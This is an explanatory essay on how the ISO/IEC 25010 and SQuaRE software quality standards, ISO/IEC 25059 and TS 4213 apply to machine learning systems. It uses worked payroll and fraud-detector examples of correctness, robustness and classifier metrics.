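# Do Software Product Quality Models Fit Machine Learning Systems?

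## What a software quality model is and how it reaches a verdict

A software quality model is a structured list of the properties that make a software product good. Engineers use it to write requirements, take measurements and judge the results. The model divides broad characteristics, such as reliability, into narrower sub-characteristics, such as fault tolerance. The best-known model is ISO/IEC 25010, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It belongs to the ISO/IEC 25000 series, called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation).

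Suppose a city council wants to buy a payroll system for its 3,000 employees and asks two consultants whether a certain product is good enough. One has watched it run and likes it. The other finds the screens confusing and has heard of a bug in overtime pay. Both may be right, but the council still can't decide. It needs an answer that either consultant would have reached alone, so the two must agree beforehand which properties matter, how to measure each one, and what score is good enough. The evaluation standard ISO/IEC 25040 (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists a buyer's choice between products as one of the situations the SQuaRE method is for.

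McCall and colleagues presented a model of this sort, the General Electric model, in 1977. The first international standard, ISO/IEC 9126, followed in December 1991 with six characteristics: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. ISO/IEC 25010 replaced it in 2011 and had eight, because it made security and compatibility separate characteristics. The second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) added safety as a ninth and renamed usability "interaction capability" and portability "flexibility". The nine characteristics have 40 sub-characteristics, up from 31 in 2011.

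| Characteristic | What an evaluator asks | Sub-characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Does the product offer the functions its users need, with correct results? | completeness, correctness, appropriateness |
| Performance efficiency | Is it fast enough, and how much processor, memory and energy does it use? | time behaviour, resource utilization, capacity |
| Compatibility | Can it exchange data with other products and share a machine with them? | co-existence, interoperability |
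| Interaction capability | Can the intended users operate it? | appropriateness recognizability, learnability, operability, user error protection, user engagement, inclusivity, user assistance, self-descriptiveness |
| Reliability | Does it keep working, and recover when it fails? | faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability |
| Security | Does it protect data and withstand attack? | confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability, authenticity, resistance |
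| Maintainability | Can its maintainers change it without breaking it? | modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability, testability |
| Flexibility | Does it adapt to new requirements, workloads and environments? | adaptability, scalability, installability, replaceability |
| Safety | Does it avoid endangering life, health, property or the environment? | operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning, safe integration |

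All nine characteristics concern the product itself. The 2011 standard also had a model of "quality in use", the outcome for people when they use the system in a given setting. In 2023 the committee moved that model into its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019. arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software architecture, lists the model's three characteristics as beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. For the payroll system, product quality includes whether it computes overtime correctly, while quality in use includes whether the clerks finish the pay run by Thursday and whether a late payment causes anybody to miss the rent. *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use* proposes new measures because the existing measurement standard, ISO/IEC 25022, predates beneficialness and acceptability.

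### From a need to a rating

The SQuaRE chain begins with a stakeholder's need. The council's personnel office, for example, wants every employee to receive the right net pay on the 25th. The need to pay on that date falls under performance efficiency and reliability, while the need to pay the right amount falls under functional suitability. Within functional suitability, the evaluator picks functional correctness because the concern is wrong results. A missing function would fall under functional completeness.

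Next comes a quality measure, a defined calculation that turns the sub-characteristic into a number. ISO/IEC 25023 is the catalogue of these. In the January 2026 draft of its new edition, ISO/IEC (2026) measures functional correctness as

X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. A function is incorrect if it "does not provide a reasonable and acceptable outcome" for its intended objective. The formula is not new. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) quote it, in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, from the edition then in force.

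Suppose the payroll specification lists 50 functions. A tester works out sample payslips by hand, compares them with the system's, and finds that two functions, overtime on public holidays and the repayment of salary advances, are wrong. Then X = 1 − 2/50 = 0.96.

ISO/IEC deliberately gives no passing values in 25023 because they depend on the kind of product, the integrity level and what users need. The buyer and supplier have to set the threshold that determines whether 0.96 is good enough. *JIS X 25040*, the Japanese Standards Association's version of the evaluation standard, lists what a usable quality requirement must contain, including the measure, a target value and the tolerance around it. If the council's contract requires 0.98, at most one function in 50 can be wrong, so 0.96 fails.

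In the last step, rating, the evaluator compares the measured value with levels set in advance. These may be pass and fail or a scale; in JSA's example, a response time falls in the "very good" band. The evaluator then combines the ratings of single properties into ratings for sub-characteristics, then for characteristics, and finally for the whole product. The result is a verdict, a score or a list of recommendations. Whether to buy the product is a separate decision that also depends on price and delivery date. The council may sensibly buy a product that failed on two functions if the supplier promises to fix them by March.

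The source of the criteria limits what the evaluator can report. An evaluator can use a contract specification to pass or fail a product, but according to JSA it is unsuitable for scoring one. To score a product, the evaluator needs a ready-made, prioritised set of criteria for that category of product, which the standard calls a diagnostic model. A government, an industry body or a company draws up this model.

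All this gets the council a good part of the way towards an answer two consultants would share, and most of their agreement comes from what they settle before measuring anything. The evaluator has to define in advance how rigorous the evaluation will be, including how repeatable and reproducible its measurements are, and the final report must contain what somebody else would need to repeat it. But the ratio counts every function equally, so an error in income tax that affects 3,000 people counts as much as an error in salary advances that affects four. ISO/IEC also warns that any value depends on the quality and extent of the testing, and a second tester who never tries a public holiday will report 0.98 for the same product. Evaluators may leave out or alter the recommended measures if they give a reason, and the draft marks some measures, such as the one for engaging user interfaces, as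 being of unknown reliability.

### Standards for products, processes, data and management

ISO/IEC 25010 and 25023 are standards for the product the council is buying. Other standards cover how people build it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 sets out the processes of a software life cycle, and the ISO/IEC 33000 series deals with assessing such processes. ISO/IEC 25012 provides a separate quality model for data, which for payroll would bear on whether the staff's bank details are accurate and up to date. Management system standards, such as ISO 9001, set requirements for how an organisation runs itself.

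ISO/IEC presents all of these as compatible things to use together, but none of them substitutes for another. A supplier with an ISO 9001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it has a working quality management system, but its payroll program may still have the overtime bug. A chaotic two-person firm can also ship a payroll program with no incorrect functions. Good processes make good products more likely, and a buyer who has only the process evidence is relying on that likelihood.

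### The complaint that 25010 is impractical

Many practitioners find the model hard to use even on ordinary software such as payroll. arc42 criticized both the 2011 edition and the 2022 draft of its successor, objecting to overlapping terms and to the absence of safety, scalability, deployability and code quality. It could not distinguish the "suitability" in functional suitability from the sub-characteristic beneath it, and it found the draft's definitions of flexibility and maintainability, both of which concern ease of change, too similar. The document also had no worked examples and cost almost 140 Swiss francs.

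The more interesting objection is to the standard's tree structure, which puts each sub-characteristic under exactly one characteristic. arc42 argues that quality doesn't divide that way. Testability sits under maintainability, but developers also consider it indispensable to reliability. Availability sits under reliability, but it also affects usability, since nobody can use a system that is down. arc42 has a reason to criticize the standard, because it offers a rival model that lets users tag a property with several headings. Still, the objection seems right to anyone who has tried to file a real requirement under one branch.

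The 2023 edition addressed some of these criticisms. It added safety, which arc42 welcomed, and included scalability under flexibility. Some of the remaining gaps look smaller one level down, in the catalogue of measures, where the 2026 draft of 25023 covers conformity to coding rules, module complexity and energy consumption. The objections to the tree structure and the price remain. TMAP's *Quality characteristics* keeps the 2011 list because, in TMAP's opinion, the changes "don't improve quality engineering & testing". It advises teams to choose their own characteristics, which is consistent with 25023, where evaluators also begin by selecting the ones that apply.

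### Three assumptions

These complaints are about usability, and a patient team can work around them. Machine learning causes a different problem, because the payroll evaluation depended on three unstated assumptions.

One is that a specification defines what is correct. The tester could call the overtime function wrong because a collective agreement sets the holiday rate. Programmers write such rules into code, but a trained model derives its behaviour from examples, and often no document exists that would settle a disputed case. Kuwajima and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker DENSO, give the example of the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. Pedestrians may be old or young, and may carry bags or umbrellas. B cannot be counted without deciding whether detecting them all is one function or dozens. A cannot be counted dependably either, because a slight change to the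 image can flip the result, making the same function right on one picture and wrong on a nearly identical one.

The 2026 draft of 25023 offers a way round this. Alongside functional correctness, it has a measure called functional accuracy, which counts test cases within a single function. ISO/IEC gives the example of an image classifier that gets 10 pictures out of 100 wrong and so scores 0.9. The score depends on which hundred pictures the tester chose, so Kuwajima and colleagues would treat the test data as the specification and have the parties agree on its make-up. In their example, 40% of the images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with separate required hit rates, such as 90% of pedestrians on a fine day and 85% on a fine night. Specifying the conditions is an improvement, but whoever labels the images still decides what counts as a pedestrian.

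The payroll evaluation also assumed that an evaluator can assess attributes one at a time. This is only approximately true of ordinary software, since encryption slows software down and arc42's testability belongs in two places. But a programmer can correct the holiday rate in one module without changing the rest of the code, so most of the earlier ratings still hold. The parts of a trained model depend on one another, which engineers describe as "change anything, change everything". A developer who retrains a pedestrian detector to do better at night changes parameters throughout the model, and may find that the detector has become worse in rain or less stable under small disturbances. Every earlier rating is then out of date, including those for attributes the developer did not intend to change.

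Finally, quality models assume that software will keep behaving as it did when tested. Payroll code gives the same output for the same input until somebody edits it. When tax law changes, it does so on a published date, so people know to test again. A trained model can get worse while its code and parameters stay the same, because the world that supplies its inputs no longer matches the data its developers tested it on. Specialists call this distributional shift or concept drift, and it can happen without notice. Testing can also miss rare failures. One that occurs once in a million kilometres will probably not turn up during the test period, so measures such as mean time between failures come out too favourable.

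Kuwajima and colleagues tried to count how much of the SQuaRE method these differences affect. They checked each of the 366 elements used in SQuaRE's measures, the variables in its formulas, against four traits of machine learning models: missing requirements specification, missing design specification, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. They judged 20 of the 1,464 combinations to be affected, none of them under performance efficiency, compatibility or security. That makes sense for response times and file formats, but the count looks too low for security, since the same paper discusses adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly to make a model err.

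The count reflects the judgement of three authors, who used the older measures and gave every element the same weight. Equal weighting makes the 20 elements, out of 1,464, look less important than they are. They include both parts of the formula for functional correctness, the first thing the council wanted to know about its payroll system. A buyer of a machine learning system could fill in most of the SQuaRE form and still not know how often the product is right. ISO/IEC has since extended the product model to AI systems in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25059.

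## What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI systems

ISO/IEC (2023) published ISO/IEC 25059 on 28 June 2023 as an extension of the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. Most of the older model is unchanged and still applies. Natale, in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the eight product characteristics stayed the same, as did the five that then made up quality in use (effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage). The committee added five sub-characteristics to the product model and two to quality in use, and it attached a note to functional correctness.

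| Sub-characteristic | Parent in the 2023 edition | Definition, shortened: the degree to which... |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (amended) | functional suitability | the system gives correct results with the precision needed |
| Functional adaptability | functional suitability | it accurately acquires information from data or earlier actions and uses it in future predictions |
| Robustness | reliability | it keeps its level of functional correctness under any circumstances |
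| User controllability | usability | a user can intervene appropriately and in time |
| Intervenability | security | an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard |
| Transparency | usability, and also satisfaction in quality in use | appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | freedom from risk, in quality in use | the system mitigates potential risk to society |

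Suppose the council buys its payroll system and then adds a trained model that flags doubtful overtime claims for a clerk to check before payday. All seven rows of the table apply to the model.

### Correctness and robustness

The older method had the most trouble with functional correctness, which ISO/IEC (2023) changes only slightly. The standard keeps the definition but states in a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". It explains that people expect a certain error rate from probabilistic methods.

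Functional correctness is a matter of degree, so a quality model can keep it for AI systems even though they usually don't have it in all circumstances. The payroll system that scored 0.96 didn't either. Errors in a trained model are different, however. A wrong holiday rate in the payroll system is a defect that the supplier can find and fix. A trained model makes errors at a certain rate, which its supplier may be able to lower, but the supplier usually can't list the cases that will go wrong.

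ISO/IEC concludes that evaluators must measure correctness and incorrectness "carefully", and refers them to ISO/IEC TS 4213 for measures that suit classifiers. The overtime model shows why. Suppose employees submit 1,000 claims a month and 20 of them are wrong. A model that flags nothing classifies 980 claims correctly, scores 0.98 and meets the threshold in the council's contract. A model that flags 60 claims, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones, makes 44 mistakes (42 false alarms and two misses). It scores 0.956 and fails, although any payroll office would prefer it. The definition does not help the council choose between the two models because it does not distinguish one kind of error from another.

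Robustness, the new sub-characteristic of reliability, depends directly on this number. The draft standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) defined robustness as maintaining a "level of performance". The published edition uses "functional correctness" instead, and an annex explains why. Developers often say "performance" when they mean how often a model is right, but SQuaRE already uses the word for speed and resource use. The stricter term avoids this confusion.

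The circumstances ISO/IEC lists include unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs and external interference. The list also puts reliability under "environmental conditions", although robustness is itself part of reliability, and it ends with attributes of proper operation, which are not circumstances. No system is robust under literally any circumstances, so whoever tests robustness has to replace "any circumstances" with a list of conditions.

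The relative form of the definition causes more trouble than the word "any". The model that flags nothing keeps its 0.98 however badly somebody scans the timesheets, so by this definition it is as robust as a system can be. An evaluator will learn very little from the robustness score without the correctness results behind it. ISO/IEC acknowledges that functional correctness, robustness and performance efficiency can trade off against one another, but only in one sentence. The quality model is still structured as if an evaluator could rate attributes one at a time.

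### Adaptability without a scale

Functional adaptability, which ISO/IEC describes as the ability of a system to adapt itself to a changing environment, concerns the third assumption behind the payroll evaluation, that software keeps behaving as it did when tested. A system can qualify without learning continuously, for example by switching between classification models in response to events. The council's system could therefore qualify by switching to a separate model for the summer, when the council employs seasonal staff.

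More functional adaptability is not always better. ISO/IEC says it differs from the other characteristics because its consequences "cannot be interpreted using a straight-line linear scale" from bad to good. A system may reinforce an uncertain decision because it made the same decision before. The council's clerks, for example, check only the claims that the model flags. If it happens to start by flagging many night-shift claims, the clerks will find errors in those and none in the day-shift claims they never open. A model that learns from those results will flag more night-shift claims every month.

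This admission undermines rating, the last step of the SQuaRE method, because it is hard to set levels for a property that may do harm at its maximum. The council could still write a testable requirement, such as that the model must regain its old hit rate within a month of a new collective agreement. That would be a sensible contract clause, but it would measure correctness over time rather than adaptability. The council could instead freeze the model and retest it every quarter. This may well be the better choice for software that affects people's pay, even though the frozen model would have low functional adaptability under ISO/IEC 25059.

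Adaptation also means that every other measurement applies only to the version tested. As ISO/IEC points out, a system that learns continuously can give different results for the same inputs. Randomness can also cause this variation. Chatbots commonly pick their words with some randomness, so even one that has stopped learning can give different answers to the same question.

### Two kinds of control

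User controllability and intervenability both concern a person stepping in. A clerk who clears a mistaken flag is using user controllability, which ISO/IEC includes because nobody can completely rule out unexpected behaviour. Intervenability requires that an operator can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one, for example by switching the model off the night before payday because it has flagged half the workforce.

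User controllability and intervenability are hard to tell apart as the standard describes them. The explanation of user controllability extends "user" to any human or other external agent, and both explanations refer the reader to "controllability" in ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard. ISO/IEC 25010 already included operability, which covers how well a system's attributes support operation and control. ISO/IEC calls intervenability "more fundamental" than operability because its purpose is to prevent harm. Evaluators can use that distinction if they decide beforehand who counts as a user and who counts as an operator. They also have to define "timely", since two days may be soon enough for an overtime claim, but the driver of a car with a faulty pedestrian detector has a second or less.

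The evaluation guide ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) lists intervenability under security, with confidentiality and integrity, but lists user controllability under usability. Putting intervenability under security is odd, because switching off a malfunctioning model doesn't protect data or repel attackers. The most likely explanation is that the 2011 product model had no safety characteristic to put it under.

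### Transparency and risk to society

Transparency appears in both the product quality model and the quality in use model. In the product quality model, it means that appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. This information can cover the system's functions, training data, benchmark results and logs, as well as the management practices of the organisation responsible for it. ISO/IEC expects transparency to help buyers choose a suitable system and understand its limits, and to help engineers investigate malfunctions. In the quality in use model, transparency is part of satisfaction, alongside trust, usefulness, pleasure and comfort.

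The definition of transparency is about communication, and a supplier can communicate a great deal about a model that nobody understands. It could give the council forty clear pages on a neural network's training data and benchmarks even if no engineer can reconstruct why the network flagged a particular claim. That is good transparency under the definition but poor transparency under the explanation that follows, in which a system with low transparency has internal workings "which are difficult to inspect externally". An employee who asks why the model delayed her claim wants explainability, which Natale says the committee left to other standards.

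Societal and ethical risk mitigation is the least measurable of the additions. Its note covers accountability, fairness, transparency, explainability, professional responsibility, human values, privacy, human control of technology, community involvement, the rule of law, international norms of behaviour and labour practices. These themes come from ISO/IEC TR 24368 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which presents them as a "non-exhaustive" list and also includes international human rights.

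The council could not act on a single score for these twelve. Some of them conflict. To find out whether the model flags more claims from migrant workers, the council needs to know which of its employees are migrants, but a strict view of privacy would rule out collecting that information. Professional responsibility and labour practices describe the supplier more than its software. Several of the twelve are also covered elsewhere, so an evaluator who adds up scores will count some things two or three times. Transparency appears in two other places, human control overlaps with both kinds of intervention, and accountability is a sub-characteristic of security.

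### An earlier proposal

Four years before the standard came out, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) set out what such an extension might contain in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Kuwajima also took part in the DENSO count of affected measures. They went through the elements of SQuaRE's existing measures to find what needed repair. To find what was missing, they took the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published in April 2019 by an expert group the European Commission had set up, and tried to match each requirement to a SQuaRE heading, but most had no match.

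Kuwajima and Ishikawa's main changes address the problem of counting, which came up with the pedestrian detector. They propose that domain experts split the data into parts, such as one type of pedestrian in one kind of weather, and treat each part as a function. The evaluator must also state which data a count refers to. In their scheme, the training data stand for the design specification, the test data for the requirements, and the data from operation for actual use. Each count also needs some indication of its uncertainty.

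They found other measures with no accepted technique. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a program, and a neural network has only one, so every network gets the same score. They suggested counting parameters, layers or arithmetic operations instead, and adding a measure of how stable the behaviour is. The measure for how long a modification takes fails because nobody knows in advance how long training will take.

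| Kuwajima and Ishikawa's proposal | Closest match in ISO/IEC 25059:2023 |
|---|---|
| Turn usability into "collaboratability", with controllability, explainability and collaboration effectiveness | User controllability and transparency, under usability |
| Add mitigation of risk to human autonomy | "Human control of technology", one of the twelve values |
| Add mitigation of risk from unfair bias | "Fairness", another of the twelve |
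| Add privacy to security | "Privacy", another of the twelve |
| Treat adversarial examples as data corruption, under integrity | Adversarial inputs, under robustness |
| Measure robustness as behavioural complexity, under maintainability | Robustness, under reliability |
| Split the function by data, name the data set, state the uncertainty | No sub-characteristic |

The resemblance doesn't prove influence, since Natale says only that attributes from "numerous sources" proved useful. The standard covers nearly all the additions, in coarser form, but offers almost nothing for the repairs to counting. The repairs seem to need a standard more, because a council can think of fairness without one but will struggle to work out how many functions its overtime model has.

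Kuwajima and Ishikawa also handled accountability differently, placing it at a "meta-level" rather than among the product's properties. They defined it as the demand that an evaluator be able to produce the evidence behind every rating. This makes more sense than listing it beside privacy and fairness, because a rating of any property, whether fairness or speed, needs evidence.

### The draft second edition

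The 2023 edition was soon out of date. It extended the 2011 model in the same year that ISO/IEC replaced that model, and by 31 October 2023, four months after publication, ISO/IEC had marked it for revision. National standards bodies voted on a new draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June 2026 the project was still at ISO/IEC's "close of voting" stage. By September, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* listed it as a final draft international standard (FDIS), which would put it one stage further on, but arc42 doesn't publish the standard, so this is only a hint. The European committee's entry for the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), gives a publication date of 18 July 2027.

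The draft revision mostly aligns ISO/IEC 25059 with the new 25010. Usability becomes interaction capability, and the product model grows to nine characteristics, now including safety, and 46 sub-characteristics, 40 from 25010 and six for AI. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) had already added safety and data quality to the 2023 model for safety-critical products, and called the absence of safety notable. The paper is wrong, however, that the 2011 product model had a safety characteristic for the committee to leave out. Although the draft adds safety, it still keeps intervenability under security.

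The draft's quality-in-use model follows ISO/IEC 25019, which no longer includes satisfaction as a characteristic, so transparency is no longer a subcharacteristic of satisfaction. The twelve values under societal and ethical risk mitigation are unchanged, but the definition now covers ethical risks as well as societal ones.

The draft improves the terms for describing control. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent, and a control point is a part of the interface, such as a switch, where somebody can apply a control. "Engagement of control" is the process in which the controller takes over a set of control points. An evaluator could count these points and time the takeover, which is more than the 2023 wording allowed. The definition of control needs review because it has a stray note about social sustainability and "amenities", evidently pasted from the previous entry.

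Environmental sustainability, the only new product sub-characteristic, comes under performance efficiency. The standard defines everything else it adds to the product model as the "degree to which" a system does something. CEN's text defines environmental sustainability as a "state in which the ecosystem and its functions are maintained" for present and future generations. That is a state of the planet, so no evaluator can score an overtime model on it. The definition comes from ISO 17889-1, a standard for ceramic tiles. In practice, evaluators will probably use energy consumption instead, which the new catalogue of measures already covers. The draft also defines environmental risk mitigation for quality in use, and that definition does concern the product.

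The other large addition is a model for AI services, derived from ISO/IEC TS 25011. CEN's text gives the reason that users and organisations need good support for their AI systems. The model has three new terms:

- Traceability is the degree to which people can trace the outcomes of the service to or from the users' needs.
- Service adaptability is the degree to which the provider can adapt the service to factors such as the skill of its employees, its style of communication with users, or the instruments available.
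- Customizability is the degree to which the provider can customise the service at users' request.

These definitions suit a help desk better than a model that customers access over the internet. The definition of traceability connects outcomes with needs and does not mention decisions, though a buyer might expect the term to mean a record of how the system reached a decision. "Adaptability" has three meanings in the same document, because it is also the name of a sub-characteristic of flexibility.

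### What the standard claims to do

Many of these faults matter less given the standard's stated scope. It provides "consistent terminology for specifying, measuring and evaluating AI system quality" and a list people can use to check whether their requirements are complete. Its scope does not include setting quality thresholds or judging whether a system is good enough.

The quality model works as a checklist. The council's first list of requirements for the overtime model would probably contain a hit rate, a response time and something on data protection. If the personnel office went through ISO/IEC 25059, it would notice that nobody had decided who may stop the overtime model on the night before payday, or what to tell employees whose claims it flags. A completeness check needs no scale, so it can include functional adaptability. Even the twelve values work well enough as questions to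 ask a supplier.

On its page for the standard, ISO/IEC writes that traditional quality models do not fully capture the complexities of AI and that 25059 "closes that gap". The introduction to the standard is more cautious. In the draft version, ISO/IEC (2022) cites the finding of ISO/IEC TR 24028, its survey of AI trustworthiness, that SQuaRE "does not sufficiently address the data-driven unpredictable nature of AI systems". In that survey, ISO/IEC (2020) also called for new standards that go beyond conventional software development, and warned that conventional software testing may not always be able to measure whether an AI system achieves the planned result.

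ISO/IEC answered a criticism of SQuaRE by extending SQuaRE. This is defensible for terminology, since a team that already works with 25010 can learn a few new terms in an afternoon, but harder to defend for measurement. The draft second edition makes the criticism vaguer by attributing the shortcoming to "existing frameworks", where the 2022 text named SQuaRE.

An informative annex, which sets no requirements, covers how this quality-based approach relates to a risk-based one. The two can be confused, and the standard uses the word "measure" in both. A quality measure yields a number, such as 0.956, whereas a risk treatment measure is an action that removes a hazard or reduces a risk, such as a rule that clerks must clear every flag within two days.

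Quality evaluators start with a list of desirable properties and measure how much of each the product has. Risk assessors start with a harm, such as an honest night-shift worker missing the rent because the model held up her pay, then estimate how likely and how serious it is and decide what to do about it. The council would want both, because a quality evaluation can take weeks to cover properties whose failure would hurt nobody, and a risk assessment can miss a harm that nobody thought of. Both approaches cover intervenability, since the two-day rule reduces the risk only if clerks can override the model in time.

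Published criticism of 25059 is mostly about what evaluators would still need in order to apply it. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that appeared between January 2020 and January 2026. The largest group of complaints, found in 13 studies, concerns the limits of existing quality models. The objections to 25059 include too few AI-specific sub-characteristics, a lack of metrics and thresholds, no specific testing methods for its key characteristics, and gaps against the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Eleven of the 13 studies extend a model or propose a new one, which gave the researchers some reason to find fault with existing models.

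The complaint about metrics is the most serious of these. More sub-characteristics would lengthen the checklist, and ISO/IEC leaves thresholds to the buyer and supplier even for conventional software such as payroll systems. But without a defined calculation, two evaluators who agree that robustness matters can still produce numbers that can't be compared. ISO/IEC has begun to address this in a revision of TS 25058. A working group has prepared a draft, and ISO/IEC says the new edition contains a set of quality measures for the models in 25059.

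## Measuring the right object: model, component or whole system

Suppose the council also buys a model that flags suspicious claims for housing benefit. A tester runs it on 10,000 past claims, 100 of which investigators had found fraudulent. The payroll formula, X = 1 − A/B, counts functions, and the detector has only one, which it performs correctly on most claims but not all. X can therefore only be 0 or 1, and neither value shows the council how accurate the detector is. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC TS 25058, the evaluation guide for AI systems, still recommends the share of correct functions.

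The tester can count claims instead, as the draft catalogue's measure of functional accuracy does. Suppose she gets these results:

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 |

Accuracy, the share of claims that the detector classifies correctly, is (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%. A detector that never flags anything scores 99%, the same problem as with the overtime claims. Recall and precision address this. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches, 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%, and it is zero for the detector that flags nothing. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, 80 / (80 + 198) = 29%. With the real detector, investigators will open 278 files to find 80 frauds, and 20 fraudulent claims will go through.

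### What TS 4213 settles

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022), the standard for measures of this kind, gives the formulas and warns that "grossly unbalanced training data can overstate accuracy". The identical Indian edition, *IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It also suggests comparing a model with a trivial one, such as one that always picks the larger class, but not as the only comparison.

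A supplier who follows the standard still has a good deal of choice in how to score a detector. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.42 for the detector. Fβ is a version for cases where misses matter more than false alarms, or the reverse. With β = 2, which favours recall, the same detector scores 0.59. For problems with three or more classes, ISO/IEC averages F1 over the classes, and a supplier could do the same with two. If the fraudulent and honest classes count equally, the detector scores 0.71 and the one that never flags anything scores 0.50. If each class counts in proportion to its size, the scores are 0.983 and 0.985, so the detector that never flags anything again scores higher. ISO/IEC requires evaluators to report why they chose a particular average, but that only helps a reader who knows what scores the other averages would have given.

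The recall of 80% was measured on 100 frauds. The detector might have caught 75 or 86 of another 100 from the same source. The usual approximation gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 and a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. If the contract requires a recall of 75%, the detector has passed, but its true recall may be lower than that. Halving the width of the interval would take 400 frauds, which means 40,000 claims at this rate of fraud. The tester also treats the investigators' findings as the truth, so any fraud they missed counts as an honest claim.

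Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common fraud is. Suppose fraud rises to 10% of claims while the detector still catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. Among 10,000 claims, it now catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and raises 180 false alarms, so precision is 800/980, or about 82%. A supplier who tests on data with this fraud rate can therefore report 82% precision in good faith to a council that will get 29% on its own claims.

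To address this, ISO/IEC recommends test data that represents the intended use. A supplier can't avoid the problem by reporting the area under the ROC curve, a popular score based on a plot of recall against the share of honest claims flagged. Neither rate changes with the amount of fraud, so the score doesn't either, and ISO/IEC considers it poorly suited to unbalanced data.

TS 4213 also requires that models under comparison be tested on the same data, and that none of it overlap with the training data. Information can still leak between the two sets. ISO/IEC's example is a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If both sets contain recordings of the same person, the model can recognise the voice and give the right answer without having learned anything about accents. A fraud detector could similarly recognise a claimant who applies every year.

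The standard covers only classification. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a draft replacement on 29 May and has put it to its members for enquiry. The draft adds regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. None of these four tasks covers a chatbot's essays and summaries.

### From the detector to the council

The council can't tell from these figures how much fraud it will stop. Suppose its investigators have time to check only half the flagged claims before payments go out, and pick them at random. They will open 139 files and stop about 40 frauds. The council's recall is then 40%, even though the detector's is still 80%, and further testing of the model would not reveal the drop. Investigating the most suspicious claims first might help more than buying a better model.

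McCall and colleagues' old definition of correctness, which arc42 quotes, suits this case well because it depends partly on how far a program "fulfills the user's mission objectives". In TS 4213, ISO/IEC also says it is important to consider the overall system when assessing a model, but gives the subject only a short paragraph.

*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* reports that most practitioners interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues defined their requirements for the whole system but took measurements mainly on the model. The paper also describes Talia, which predicts how patients will respond to internet-delivered therapy for depression and anxiety. Microsoft specialists who worked on Talia showed that evaluating its models wasn't enough to judge the system's quality in real use.

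### Five views of a purchase-order classifier

One way to avoid the confusion is to name the thing that each attribute describes. *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2021) does this for Fujitsu's Accounting Center, which receives purchase order requests as partly structured text and sorts them into three categories. People did the sorting until Fujitsu gave the job to a classifier. Fujitsu also added a monitoring system and a correction engine that applies experts' rules to wrong classifications, and it retrained the classifier when too many errors turned up. It wanted to save time and money while staying about as accurate as people, but staff found it hard to trace a wrong classification to its cause.

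In this scheme, a requirement joins an entity (such as the trained model) to a property (such as correctness), and then to a measure and a target. Siebert and colleagues sort the entities into five views:

| View | An entity in it | One of its properties | Example measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained model | Fairness | Equalized odds: error rates are the same across groups |
| Data | Development data | Balance of classes | Ratio of classes |
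| Environment | Scope of use | Scope compliance: people use the component only as intended | Value ranges, novelty detection |
| System | Output supervision | Effectiveness at catching the classifier's errors | Rates of missed errors and false alarms |
| Infrastructure | Training algorithm | Efficiency | Time and memory used |

Correctness on development data and at runtime are separate properties here, although evaluators can use the same measures for both. The council could therefore record that its fraud detector passed on last year's claims but is failing on this year's. Siebert and colleagues treat the algorithms that train and run the model as ordinary software, so existing standards still apply to them.

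One of their examples follows the whole process, from naming an attribute to judging a model against it. The entity is a decision tree classifier, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. Its correctness is measured by F-score, which must be at least 90%, with a target of 95%. Its interpretability is measured by the size of the tree, which may have at most 20 nodes and a depth of five. They then compare two illustrative models. The smaller scores 95% with 20 nodes and a depth of three, and meets both targets. The larger scores 97%, but it has 300 nodes and a depth of ten, so it fails on interpretability. The measurements make the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide whether a readable tree is worth losing two points of F-score.

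The interpretability measure is the weak part. A person can probably follow a decision tree with 20 nodes, so the node count is informative for trees. For other kinds of model, Siebert and colleagues suggest counting parameters, but halving a neural network's parameters does not make it twice as easy to understand.

Fujitsu Laboratories tested the properties and measures with small groups of its own staff. In the first two case studies, it asked three machine learning developers, two software developers and a project manager about them. They already knew and used 77% of the 22 properties. Of the 34 measures, they used 45%, wanted to use 28%, and left out 15% because of cost or technical difficulty. Six developers, possibly including some of the same people, later judged 83% of a shorter list of measures effective. These developers knew most of the list and thought well of it, but the case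 studies did not test whether systems with better scores cause fewer problems in use.

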